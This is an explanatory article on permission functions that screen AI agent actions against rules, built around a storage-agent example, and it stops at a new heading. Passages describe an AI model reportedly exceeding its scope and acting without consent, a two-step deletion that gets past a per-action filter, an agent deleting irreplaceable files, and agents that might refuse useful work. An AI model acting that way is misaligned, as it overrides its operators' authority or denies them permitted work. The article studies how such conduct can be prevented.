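# Permission functions for AI agents: classifying actions as permissible or impermissible under a set of rules

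## What a permission function is

A permission function takes an action that an AI agent could perform and classifies it as permissible or impermissible under a given set of rules. The part of the agent that pursues the goal then chooses only among the permissible actions, which separates following the rules from getting the work done. The rules may be moral rules, laws or company policies, and the function works the same way for all of them.

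Agents built on language models act through tools, which are programs that do things like read files, send messages and change records. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's tools determine what it can do, but not what it is permitted to do. In September 2026, Reuters reported in The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, partly because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

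### The vocabulary

The word *agent* has a broad meaning in this field. Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022), who set out to design a supervisor that keeps a machine's actions within moral prescriptions, use it for a technical object that takes account of information from its environment and acts to change that environment. A thermostat fits this definition, and so does a language model with a login to a file server. They distinguish this sense from the one in the philosophy of action, where the word usually implies agency.

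An agent's *action space* is the set of actions open to it at a given moment. A *candidate action* is an action from this set that is judged before the agent performs it. The *goal* is the result the agent works towards, and the *planner* is the part of the agent that searches for or ranks actions by how well they serve that goal.

A *norm* is a rule that requires an action (an obligation), allows it (a permission) or forbids it (a prohibition). The norms that apply to an agent make up its *rule set*, R. The computer scientists Claßen and Delgrande treat norms as constraints on action, and a permission function uses them in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists two further statuses. An *omissible* action is one the agent may leave undone, and an *optional* action is one it may either perform or leave undone. In ordinary speech, "permitted" often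 means optional, but the technical sense also covers obligatory actions. For example, a driver who must stop at a red light is also permitted to stop.

A permission function only classifies actions as permissible or impermissible, but its outputs also contain information about obligations. If the rules require an agent to take one particular action, the function classifies every alternative as impermissible.

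### The storage agent

For example, an agent might have the goal of freeing space on a company's server. It can free 40 GB by deleting temporary files, 60 GB by compressing archives, or 120 GB by deleting old customer records. It can also ask the administrator what to do, or do nothing, neither of which frees any space. The company has two rules.

- Rule 1: No one may delete customer records without the data officer's approval.
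- Rule 2: Between 09:00 and 17:00, only the backup service may alter files.

If deleting a file and compressing it both count as altering it, and an action is allowed unless a rule forbids it, the verdicts are as follows.

| Candidate action | Space freed | 11:00, no approval | 20:00, no approval | 20:00, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 40 GB | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
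| Delete old customer records | 120 GB | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Compress archives | 60 GB | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
| Ask the administrator | 0 GB | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Do nothing | 0 GB | permissible | permissible | permissible |

The planner chooses only from the permissible rows. At 20:00 it chooses to compress files, or to delete the customer records if the data officer has approved that. At 11:00 no useful action is permissible, so the best it can do is ask.

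If the data officer's approval arrives at 11:00, the verdicts don't change, because the approval satisfies Rule 1 but not Rule 2. Zhou and Zhang describe the same pattern in an office assistant that prepares a report. The assistant may have access to a document without the authority to send it to anyone.

Who approves also matters. Zhou and Zhang use *approval* to mean an explicit confirmation from a user or a designated reviewer, as distinct from information that only influences a decision. If the storage agent asks the administrator, who replies that the old records can go, the agent has learned something useful about the records but still doesn't have permission to delete them, because Rule 1 names the data officer.

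Rule 2 makes the agent's identity matter. If the backup service compressed the same archives at 11:00, it would break no rule. The verdict therefore depends on the action, the time, the circumstances (such as approvals) and the agent, which are the four arguments in the full notation, Perm_R(a, t, c, g).

Rules as plain as these go easily into a formal language. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses one called AOPL, which has separate predicates for authorisations and obligations. Rule 1 would read roughly like this:

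¬permitted(delete_records) if ¬approved_by_data_officer

The symbol ¬ means "not". A duty not to delete the records would use the other predicate, obl, and be written obl(¬delete_records). AOPL also has a form for rules that hold "normally" but allow exceptions. Neither of the company's two rules allows exceptions.

### Classifying and ranking

A permission function classifies actions as permissible or impermissible, while a planner ranks them. In a chess program, for example, one routine finds the legal moves and another looks for the best of them, so an illegal move is never available, however large an advantage it would bring. But an illegal chess move is not a move in the game at all, whereas an agent with the right password can delete a file that the rules protect. Someone therefore has to build a barrier that stops the agent from taking impermissible actions.

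Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give an exact version of this division for company software. In their scheme an action is feasible only if it meets every one of a list of yes-or-no conditions, which concern the identity of whoever started the task, the tool, the data, the budget, any approval that the action needs, and so on. Leaving out the symbols for state, context and policy, they define the admissible set as

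A_adm = {a ∈ A : Feasible(a) = 1 and Risk(a) ≤ ρ_max}

where A is the action space and ρ_max is a ceiling on risk. The agent's reasoner may then look for the most useful action inside A_adm. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the agent can never select an action that fails the feasibility conditions, whatever its utility. The proof is short, because feasibility enters the selection problem as a constraint and utility only as a quantity to maximise. For the storage agent this means that the size of the customer records has no bearing on the verdict. If they took up 12,000 GB instead of 120, the planner would rank their deletion far above everything else, and without the data officer's approval the deletion would be exactly as impermissible as before.

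Classifications can use numbers, just as rankings can. The risk ceiling in that definition classifies actions by comparing each one's risk with a fixed limit, not with the risk of the other actions. A ranking needs alternatives to compare, and it always has a top option, however bad the options are, whereas a classification can reject all of them.

Some moral theories combine permission and planning. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) treat ethical principles as abstract rules for determining whether a course of action is morally permissible. One of these principles is utilitarianism, under which an agent ought to perform the available action with the greatest overall utility. If a programmer used that principle as the rule set R, the permission function would have to rank all the candidate actions before it could classify any of them. It would usually permit only one, leaving the planner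 only to break ties. Separating permission from planning is therefore worthwhile only when the rules tend to permit several actions.

Working systems often return three answers. The authorisation procedure in Tripathi and colleagues can allow a tool call, deny it, or require approval for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes software in which users write rules that lead to *allow*, *ask* or *deny*. When several rules match, the software applies the most restrictive one, and when no rule matches, it asks the user. The third answer fits the two-valued scheme fairly easily, because "ask" combines two verdicts. Deleting the customer records without approval is impermissible, and asking for approval, which is a different action, is permissible.

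According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stop to get the user's consent before going further with its work. Jain spoke of a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task meets friction. Exceeding scope and laziness are faults in different parts of an agent. A storage agent that does nothing at 20:00 has broken no rule but has a poor planner. One that deletes the customer records at 11:00 may have an excellent planner, but it lacks a working *filter*, the component that removes impermissible candidates before the planner chooses. The second agent would look better if we counted only the gigabytes freed, which is why Zhou and Zhang insist that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. The trade-off remains even when the two faults are separated, because Rule 2 can make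 the company wait up to eight hours on any working day when the server fills up.

### Permitted and right

A verdict of "permissible" is always relative to a rule set. Tripathi and colleagues show that their gate blocks no action that satisfies all the declared conditions and the risk ceiling. They note that this result is relative to the policy as encoded, and they do not claim that the policy is complete.

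An action can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose the temporary files hold the only copy of a colleague's unsaved work. Deleting them at 20:00 breaks neither rule but is still wrong. The rules can also forbid the right action. If the server is minutes from failing at 11:00 and a clinic depends on it, deleting some temporary files may well be the right thing to do, but Rule 2 forbids it. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule.

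Including moral rules in R would narrow this gap but not close it. Lindner and colleagues describe utilitarianism, deontology, three versions of a do-no-harm principle and the principle of double effect, which differ on which actions are permissible. A function that uses one of these principles determines whether an action is permissible according to that principle, but whether the principle is correct remains a question for moral philosophy. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues deliberately avoid that question. They use "ethical" to mean conforming to a concrete set of expectations about how a machine should behave, and they leave the justification of those expectations to others.

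Permission functions belong to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the customer's funds and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit agent acts on general ethical principles, which it interprets to fit different situations. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues observe that designers typically make an implicit agent by removing unethical actions from the available choices, which is what a permission function does for a planner. On that account the storage agent is implicit, and checking the clock for Rule 2 is much like checking a withdrawal limit. A rule such as "do not harm customers" would be different, since some part of the machine would have to interpret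 it case by case. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line even for simple machines. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield describes a robot that simulates the consequences of each possible next action and then chooses by fixed harm-minimisation rules. He counts it as explicit, though he also calls it an "ethical zombie". Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably disagree, because they class even a machine that calculates the course of action with the highest utility as implicit when it has no autonomy over the ethical question. They think the classification matters legally, because an implicit agent that breaks a rule is a defective product and ordinary product liability applies, whereas an explicit agent that breaks one may have no defect at all. They doubt that current tort law can deal with the second case.

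## What counts as an action

The storage agent's table classified five actions separately, one per row. A permission function can also classify a whole plan, or everything the agent has done and observed since it was switched on. The same rules can produce different verdicts depending on which of these the function classifies.

### Single actions and doing nothing

The simplest model judges one action at a time. A *state*, s, is a description of how things stand at a given moment, and A(s) is the agent's action space in that state. Research on automated planning, the study of programs that work out sequences of actions to reach a goal, has a standard way of defining A(s). In the version that Lindner and colleagues use, an action is a pair ⟨pre, eff⟩. The precondition, pre, lists the facts that must hold before the agent can perform the action, and the effect, eff, lists the facts that the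 action changes. Then

A(s) = {a : pre(a) holds in s}

For example, the storage agent can compress archives only if uncompressed archives exist. Preconditions don't depend on the rules, so deleting the customer records stays in A(s) at 11:00, even though both rules forbid it.

Lindner and colleagues also include doing nothing in every action space, as an empty action ε with no preconditions or effects. This matters because rules can forbid doing nothing. If the company requires the agent to back up the mail server at 23:00, then ε is impermissible at that time, like every other alternative to the backup. If a programmer leaves ε out of A(s) and the filter returns an empty set, the agent does nothing without any check on whether the rules allow it.

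Although ε has no effects, the world may change while the agent does nothing. The formalism includes *exogenous actions*, events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. Lindner and colleagues use them to model the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The trolley moves forward at times 1 and 2, and if the bystander chooses ε, five people die. Their do-no-harm principle permits choosing ε because it applies only to harm that the agent's own actions cause. A stricter principle, modelled on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids doing nothing whenever some other plan would have prevented the harm.

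Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who protests against cuts at his university by staying away from a party. One proposal is that his omission is the same event as whatever he did instead, such as going to a bar, but he could have made the same protest by sleeping through the party. A permission function can be defined without settling this question, because ε is only a label for an option that the rules may permit or forbid. However, the rules must specify which omissions matter. At any moment an agent is failing to do countless things, and failing to back up the mail server is a fault only because the company requires the backup.

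Broad rules against inaction are hard to follow. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made an early attempt to build harm avoidance into planning software. They warned that an agent with a duty to prevent harm might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers.

### One event, many descriptions

Rule 1 forbids a *type* of action, deleting customer records without approval. A type covers many particular acts, such as an agent deleting one folder at 20:04 on a Tuesday. The permission function classifies an act before it happens, so it receives only a description, usually a command such as "erase folder 7". Whether Rule 1 applies depends on what is in folder 7, which the command doesn't state.

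The philosopher Donald Davidson described someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. On his view this is one action with three descriptions, and it is intentional under only the first two. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who works a lever to pump poisoned water to a house. He moves his hands, pumps water and poisons the inhabitants, and Anscombe also counted this as one action.

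Other philosophers, including Kim and Goldman, count three actions, because moving one's hands, pumping and poisoning are different properties. Anscombe replied that this was like counting the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men. But her own view has the awkward consequence that the man's moving his hands caused itself, since he caused the poisoning by moving his hands and she counts the two as the same action.

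This matters for a permission function because a function gives one verdict for each input. If erasing folder 7 is the same action as deleting the customer records, it can't be permissible as the first and impermissible as the second. The obvious solution, if the rules allow whatever they don't forbid, is to permit an action only when it passes under all its descriptions:

Perm_R(a) = 1 if and only if R forbids a under none of its true descriptions

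On Kim and Goldman's view, the agent would be performing several actions at once and would still have to avoid every forbidden one, so the result is the same. Programmers can therefore ignore the metaphysical question, but they have to decide which descriptions of an action their software will work out. The list has no natural end because each consequence of an action supplies a further description of it, which Joel Feinberg called the "accordion effect".

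Whether an action is permissible can depend on how the modeller labels it. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that looks after an elderly man called Frank and is trying to get him to exercise. The robot can beg him, or it can lie by telling him that it will be decommissioned if it can't keep him healthy. The model marks lying as intrinsically bad and begging as neutral, so any plan that includes the lie is impermissible. But in both cases the robot just utters a sentence. If the modeller had entered the false sentence as "encourage Frank" and marked it as neutral, it would have been permissible.

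Lindner's *Permissibility Under a Description* presents a system that infers descriptions from the concrete sequence of actions a robot executes. The modeller can then assign moral values to these descriptions instead of labelling every movement in advance, but a wrong inference will produce a wrong verdict.

### The two-step deletion

Suppose it is 20:00 and the data officer hasn't approved anything. The server has a scratch disk for temporary work, and the company lets the storage agent move files there and wipe the disk. The agent moves the customer records to the scratch disk without deleting anything. It then wipes the disk, which is a routine job. Each step is a permissible type of action, but together they delete the customer records, which Rule 1 forbids.

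A function that takes the current state as input can catch this at the second step if the state includes the location of the customer records, because wiping this disk now also counts as "deleting customer records". If the state includes only the fact that the scratch disk holds 120 GB of files, the function has no basis for classifying the wipe as impermissible.

Weld and Etzioni discussed a very similar case. A software agent has orders to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Their solution was to place constraints on facts instead of on types of action. Leaving out the logical variables, a plan with n steps satisfies the constraint *dont-disturb(C)* if

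C holds in W₀ ⇒ C holds in W_j, for every j from 1 to n

where W₀ is the world at the start and W_j is the world after step j. If C is "this customer record exists somewhere", then moving the record satisfies the constraint and wiping the disk violates it.

Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint, *restore(C)*, which requires C to hold again only at the end of the plan. For example, an agent may decompress an old mail file to search it, as long as it recompresses the file afterwards. A function that required files to be compressed after every step would forbid this harmless plan, so judging steps one at a time can be too strict as well as too lenient.

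Their method assumes that only the agent changes the world. Suppose the server automatically wipes the scratch disk every midnight. The agent can then delete the records by moving them there at 20:00 and doing nothing more. The agent takes no second step that the function could forbid, and every record still exists immediately after the move. To catch this deletion, the function has to account for what will happen after the action.

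### Whole plans

Lindner and colleagues judge plans instead of single actions. They argue that a utilitarian who judged every step separately would have to forbid a temporary loss even if it was needed for a much larger gain later.

They define a planning task as Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩. V is a set of variables that describe the world, A is the set of actions (including exogenous ones), s₀ is the initial state and s⋆ is the goal. A plan π = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩ is a sequence of the agent's own actions that it can perform from s₀ and that ends in a state sₙ where the goal holds. The modeller also supplies a function u, which gives each of the agent's actions and each fact a positive, zero or negative moral value.

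Their deontological principle considers only the actions:

π is permissible if and only if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ in π

Their do-no-harm principle considers what the plan causes:

π is permissible if and only if every fact f that holds in sₙ and has u(f) < 0 also holds at the end of every plan π′ made by replacing some of the actions in π with ε

In other words, a plan may end in harm only if leaving out parts of the plan could never have avoided that harm.

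In the two-step deletion, suppose that losing the records has a value of −1, and that moving files and wiping the disk each have a value of 0. The deontological principle permits the plan ⟨move, wipe⟩ because neither action is bad in itself. Judging the whole plan adds nothing here, since the principle applies to each action separately. The do-no-harm principle forbids the plan because if ε replaces the wipe, the records survive on the scratch disk. It also forbids the plan when the wipe happens automatically at midnight. That plan contains only the move, and replacing the move with ε leaves the records safe on the main disk.

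Applying the principle requires checking what happens when several actions are replaced at once. If the records are already on the scratch disk and the plan wipes it twice, the records survive only if both wipes are left out. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ such variants, counting the original, so a plan with 40 actions has more than a trillion.

Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan under each of their principles.

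| Principle | Complexity of checking a plan |
|---|---|
| Deontology | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm (harm may be a side effect but not a means) | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological check takes time proportional to the length of the plan. For a co-NP-complete principle, one can quickly prove that a plan is impermissible once someone has found the right actions to leave out, but nobody knows a method that always proves quickly that a plan is permissible. The PSPACE-complete principles compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which in the worst case is as hard as planning itself. These results are not very informative about short plans, and ⟨move, wipe⟩ has only four variants. But they mean that a filter using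 one of the more demanding principles may need as much computation as the planner.

The do-no-harm principle considers only harm in the final state, so it can be too lenient. A plan that deletes the customer records at 20:00 and restores them from a backup at 21:00 would pass, although Rule 1 forbids the deletion itself. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding special facts that become true when harm occurs and stay true forever. If "someone deleted a record without approval" were such a fact, the deletion would still count against the plan at the end.

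### Histories

An agent built on a language model often chooses its next tool call after reading the result of the last one, so a permission function may have no complete plan to judge. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) uses a model that suits this kind of agent better.

Jilk's agent works in cycles. In cycle k it performs an action y_k from a set Y and then receives a *percept* x_k from a set X. A percept is anything the agent observes, such as a tool's reply. After n cycles the agent has a history:

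y₁x₁y₂x₂ … yₙxₙ

H is the set of all possible histories, and a rule set is a subset G ⊆ H that contains the good ones. The history "wipe the scratch disk, done" can be in G while "move the customer records to the scratch disk, done, wipe the scratch disk, done" is not. The model also covers rules about single actions, which are rules that don't depend on earlier events.

Jilk expects that rules will usually need only the recent part of a history. Relying on only that part would be risky for the storage agent, which might move the records in January and wipe the disk in June. The function would need either a very long history or an up-to-date register of where every record is.

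Jilk calls a rule set *viable* if it meets two conditions.

1. The empty history is in G.
2. For every history in G and every next percept x′, there is an action y′ such that adding y′ and x′ to the history gives another history in G.

These conditions don't ensure that an agent can always choose good actions, although Jilk says they do, because the second condition has its quantifiers in the wrong order. "For every percept there is an action" allows the right action to depend on the percept, but in his model the agent acts before the percept arrives.

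In a small counterexample, an agent must either keep or delete a customer's file, and then receives either an order to retain the file or a request to erase it. Whichever message arrives, it took effect the day before.

| Action | Retention order arrives | Erasure request arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the file | good | bad |
| Delete the file | bad | good |

Suppose the same choice comes up in every cycle, with a new file each time, and a history is in G if every cycle in it is good. The empty history is in G because it has no cycles. For each message there is a good action, so the second condition also holds, and the rule set is viable by Jilk's definition. But the agent has to act before it knows which message is coming, and any action it chooses may turn out to be bad, so no way of choosing can guarantee that it complies.

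A guarantee needs one action that is good for every percept:

∀h ∈ G ∃y′ ∈ Y ∀x′ ∈ X : hy′x′ ∈ G

The counterexample does not meet this condition. It would meet it if the agent had a third action, such as asking a lawyer, that was good whichever message arrived. Jilk's proof that no general procedure can verify an agent's compliance also needs the stronger condition, because in the counterexample a procedure could correctly answer "no" for every agent.

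The two conditions are equivalent if the last percept never affects whether a history is good, a property that Jilk calls consequence-independence. The storage agent's original two rules have this property. For example, deleting the customer records breaks Rule 1 unless the data officer has already approved it, and the server's next message can't change that.

### Dead ends

In the stronger sense, a viable rule set always leaves a compliant agent at least one permitted next action. Otherwise, an agent can follow the rules at every step and still reach a point where they permit no further action.

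For example, suppose the server no longer wipes the scratch disk automatically, and the company adds Rule 3, which forbids having customer records on the scratch disk at midnight. The agent moves the records there at 20:00, which is permissible. By 23:59 other programs have filled the space on the main disk, so the agent can't move the records back. Rule 1 forbids deleting them, and doing nothing would break Rule 3. Asking the administrator would also break Rule 3, unless the administrator fixed the problem within a minute.

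Some rule sets leave an agent with no permissible option at the first step. Under the principle based on Asimov's first law, the bystander in the trolley problem has no permissible plan. Pulling the lever leads to one death and doing nothing leads to five, and in each case the other choice would have prevented the harm.

If there are finitely many states, a program can find the dead ends in advance by working backwards. It marks every state with no permitted action, then every state in which each permitted action could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. From any unmarked state, the agent can keep complying indefinitely as long as it never takes an action that could lead to a marked one. A filter can therefore treat those actions as impermissible too. The storage agent would then have to leave the records on the main disk at 20:00, although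 no rule forbids moving them.

This takes a lot of computation because every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 30 facts give more than a billion. It also depends on a model of what the other programs on the server might do. If the model leaves out the possibility that the main disk fills up, the filter will permit the move. If it allows for every conceivable failure, it may mark almost every state and leave the agent with very few permitted actions.

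Looking ahead also weakens Jilk's claim that an agent will take a bad action under some circumstances if its rule set is not viable. An agent that starts in an unmarked state can avoid dead ends, so it may comply perfectly with a rule set that contains them.

The permission function can't guide an agent that has already reached a dead end. At 23:59 it classifies both deleting the records and leaving them on the scratch disk as impermissible, and it can't rank the two. Jilk mentions histories outside G in which an agent could still "make amends" by changing course, and considers an agent that does so preferable to one that carries on. He leaves these histories out of his model because he is concerned only with whether anyone can be certain that an agent will always be good.

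## The permission predicate and its four arguments

A permission function can apply the rules only if it has the facts that the rules mention. Its full form is

Perm_R : A × T × C × G → {0, 1}

where A is the action space, T is the set of times, C is the set of contexts and G is the set of agents. Perm_R(a, t, c, g) is 1 if the rule set R allows agent g to perform action a at time t in context c, and 0 if it doesn't. Logicians call a function with only these two values a *predicate*. The *context* c contains every other fact that the rules mention, such as approvals, free disk space and what the agent has done so far. R is a subscript because it normally stays the same while the agent works. A company that changes its rules gets a different function.

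### Why four arguments

The function needs an argument if two cases can differ only in that argument and have different verdicts. Each of the four arguments meets this test under the storage agent's two rules, which cover approval for deleting customer records (Rule 1) and altering files between 09:00 and 17:00 (Rule 2).

| What differs | Permissible | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Storage agent compresses archives at 20:00 | Storage agent deletes customer records at 20:00 |
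| Time | Storage agent compresses archives at 20:00 | Storage agent compresses archives at 10:00 |
| Context | Storage agent deletes customer records at 20:00 with approval | Storage agent deletes customer records at 20:00 without approval |
| Agent | Backup service compresses archives at 10:00 | Storage agent compresses archives at 10:00 |

A function without t would have to give the same verdict on compressing at 10:00 and at 20:00. It would either allow compressing every morning, which breaks Rule 2, or block useful work every evening. The other three rows show in the same way why the function needs its other three arguments.

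However, the pairs only show that the function needs this information, not that each piece needs its own argument. If the context included the time and the agent's name, Perm_R(a, c) would be enough. Separate arguments are a convenience, mainly because they make a programmer less likely to forget one.

The four-place form isn't a standard notation, and published functions divide up the information differently. The closest is by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, who define a company policy j as a function

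π_j(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has completed, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record about all the company's agents. In the four-place notation, P and Σ are both part of c. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The shared record matters for rules such as a bank's information barrier, which bars an agent that has accessed data on one side from taking an action involving the other. The agent may have received restricted information from another agent, so its own path is not enough to apply the rule.

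Kaptein and colleagues include no argument for time. One of their example policies forbids an agent to work outside permitted hours. They list it as depending only on the agent, so that software can check it once, before a task starts. But suppose the storage agent starts compressing at 08:50 and is still compressing at 09:10. The verdict changes even though the agent hasn't, which conflicts with their requirement that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. They could fix this by putting a clock in Σ, but an explicit argument t would have made the omission obvious.

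Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a "Right-to-Act" check that an AI system's decision must pass before anything carries it out. Lavi represents a decision as a tuple

(x, c, t, s, τ)

in which x is the operation, c the context, t the target, s the scope and τ the timing. The operation, target and scope are all part of the action a in the four-place form. Separating them is useful for Rule 1, which depends on what the agent deletes. But the tuple has no place for the agent, so compressing archives at 10:00 is the same decision for the storage agent and the backup service unless the context records who is acting. Lavi calls the tuple illustrative, and leaves the question of who may act mainly to authorisation systems, which the check is meant to supplement.

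The agent can also be part of the action. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025), a framework for software that several organisations share, defines permission as a relation between an action and the current state of the system. Every action has an actor, so compression by the storage agent and compression by the backup service are two different actions.

### From rules to a verdict

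To calculate a verdict, a program needs a condition that determines when each rule r applies, the rule's verdict v_r (1 for "allow" and 0 for "forbid"), and its priority p_r. The program then takes four steps.

1. It finds the set M of rules whose conditions hold for a, t, c and g.
2. It collects the verdicts of the rules in M.
3. If the verdicts conflict, it keeps only those of the rules with the highest priority. If these still conflict, it forbids the action.
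4. If M is empty, it returns a default value d, which the *closure rule* sets.

In symbols,

Perm_R(a, t, c, g) = d if M is empty, and otherwise min{v_r : r ∈ M and p_r is the highest priority in M}

Suppose the company adds an emergency rule that permits the storage agent to delete temporary files at any hour if less than 1 GB is free. Rule 1 has priority 3, the emergency rule has priority 2 and Rule 2 has priority 1. At 11:00 only 0.5 GB is free, and the data officer has approved nothing.

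| Candidate action | Matching rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | Rule 2 (forbid), emergency rule (allow) | permissible |
| Compress archives | Rule 2 (forbid) | impermissible |
| Delete customer records | Rule 1 (forbid), Rule 2 (forbid) | impermissible |
| Ask the administrator | none | d |

The matching rules also explain the verdict, which helps anyone reviewing what the agent did. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, requires each policy decision to include its justification and the version of the rules used.

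Without priorities, the program could forbid every action that at least one matching rule forbids. This is simple and cautious, but it allows no exceptions to prohibitions, so the emergency rule would never make a difference. Between 09:00 and 17:00, Rule 2 would always override it, and at other times the agent may delete temporary files without it if d is 1.

Fixed priorities have a drawback too, because one high-priority rule overrides any number of lower ones. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) instead describes an agent that looks for the behavior most likely to obey as many important norms as possible for as long as possible. This suits an agent that can't avoid breaking some rule. But it ranks whole courses of action, so it merges permission with planning, as utilitarianism does.

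### When no rule applies

At 11:00 the storage agent could also buy 500 GB of space from a cloud provider. None of the company's rules mentions purchases, so the verdict depends only on d.

An action is *weakly permitted* if no rule forbids it, and *strongly permitted* if some rule expressly allows it. Buying storage is weakly but not strongly permitted. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) uses the weak sense, treating permission to perform an action as the negation of a prohibition on it. Rules that grant strong permission raise puzzles of their own, such as what a permission to do one thing "or" another allows.

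With a permissive closure rule (d = 1), the agent may buy the storage. If the server isn't yet low enough on space for the emergency rule to apply, buying it is the only useful action available at 11:00, so the planner will choose it, and no rule limits the price. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* describes such a scheme, in which every feasible act starts as permissible and the norms then eliminate some.

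With a prohibitive closure rule (d = 0), the agent may not buy the storage. It also may not ask the administrator or do nothing, because no rule expressly allows either. If there is no emergency, every action is impermissible at 11:00, so the rule set isn't viable. The company would have to add permissions for asking, doing nothing, and ordinary work such as compressing archives in the evening.

The closure rule can also change the verdict on an action that the rules do mention. Rule 1 forbids deleting customer records without approval, but doesn't expressly allow deleting them with approval. If the data officer has approved the deletion and it is 20:00, no rule matches, so the deletion is permissible under the permissive closure and impermissible under the prohibitive one. Most people would read Rule 1 as allowing approved deletions, but under a prohibitive closure the rules have to state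 that permission explicitly.

Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of permission in *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*. A designer writes down *explicit* permissions, *implicit* permissions follow from these by logic, and an action is *tacitly* permitted when no prohibition on it follows. In their example, a robot at a junction has one explicit permission to cross on green and another to cross on green or flashing orange if no vehicle is coming from the right. Their logic gives the robot permission to cross on green, but not on red, nor on orange when it has no information about vehicles from the right.

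By their definitions, crossing on red is still tacitly permitted, because the designer wrote only permissions, and these don't imply a prohibition on crossing on red. Ciabattoni and colleagues conclude that an agent shouldn't act on tacit permission alone. This is good advice for a robot whose designer has listed everything it may do, but it would be bad advice for the storage agent, whose company has listed only what it may not do. A closure rule therefore has to match how people wrote the rules.

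A permissive closure rule allows any harmful action that the rule writers didn't foresee, and a prohibitive one blocks any harmless action that they forgot to list. Wrongly blocked actions are usually easier to discover, because the agent stops and somebody complains, whereas overspending may go unnoticed until the bill arrives. But stopping can also do harm, as in the example of the clinic that depends on the server. A company can also set different defaults for different types of action, for example by allowing questions and forbidding purchases when no rule covers them.

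### Forbidden by default

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, describe a planner that uses a prohibitive closure and handles rules that people state in conversation and later change. Their predicate, permissible(b, c), has two arguments, a behaviour and a context, and represents what a particular person believes to be permissible. The planner includes the predicate among a plan's preconditions, so the plan runs only if the program can prove that the behaviour is permissible.

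Each norm has a context in which it is active, a behaviour that it covers, and an evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible. Obligatory and optional norms both count as permissions. The main inference rule is roughly

permissible(b, c) if there is a permission with behaviour b₁ and context c₁ such that b entails b₁, c entails c₁, and no prohibition defeats the permission

"Entails" here means that one description is a case of the other. Telling a woman's daughter about her health, for example, entails sharing her medical records. A prohibition with behaviour b₂ that is active in context c defeats the permission in either of two situations:

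- The person stated the prohibition after the permission, and b₁ entails b₂, so the prohibition covers everything that the permission covers.
- The behaviour b entails b₂ but b₁ doesn't, so the prohibition covers this behaviour without covering the whole permission. The order of the two statements makes no difference.

The closure rule completes the system. If the program can't prove that a behaviour is permissible, it concludes that the behaviour is impermissible.

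In their example, Karli has told an agent that it may share her medical records but must not tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. When her daughter asks about her health, the permission applies and no prohibition does, so the agent answers. When her husband asks whether she takes a certain medicine, answering would also count as sharing her records, but the narrower prohibition defeats the permission, so the agent doesn't tell him.

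Together, the rules have the following results for a behaviour that both a permission and a prohibition cover.

| Scope of the prohibition | Prohibition stated later | Permission stated later |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole permission | impermissible | permissible |
| Covers only part of the permission | impermissible | impermissible |

The system therefore leans towards caution. A new general prohibition cancels an old specific permission, but a new general permission doesn't cancel an old specific prohibition. If Karli wants her husband to know about her prescriptions after all, she has to say so specifically.

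Dates and scope replace the numerical priorities here, so Karli doesn't have to rank her wishes. But repeating a rule can change its effect. Suppose the company states the emergency rule after Rule 2. Deleting temporary files is a case of altering files, so the later emergency rule stands. If the company then reissues its staff handbook with Rule 2 unchanged, and the program records this as a new statement, Rule 2 becomes the later rule and overrides the emergency permission.

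Olson and colleagues illustrate the method with this example but report no experiment. They leave to future work how obligations could lead an agent to act, and how to combine the beliefs of several people.

### A third verdict

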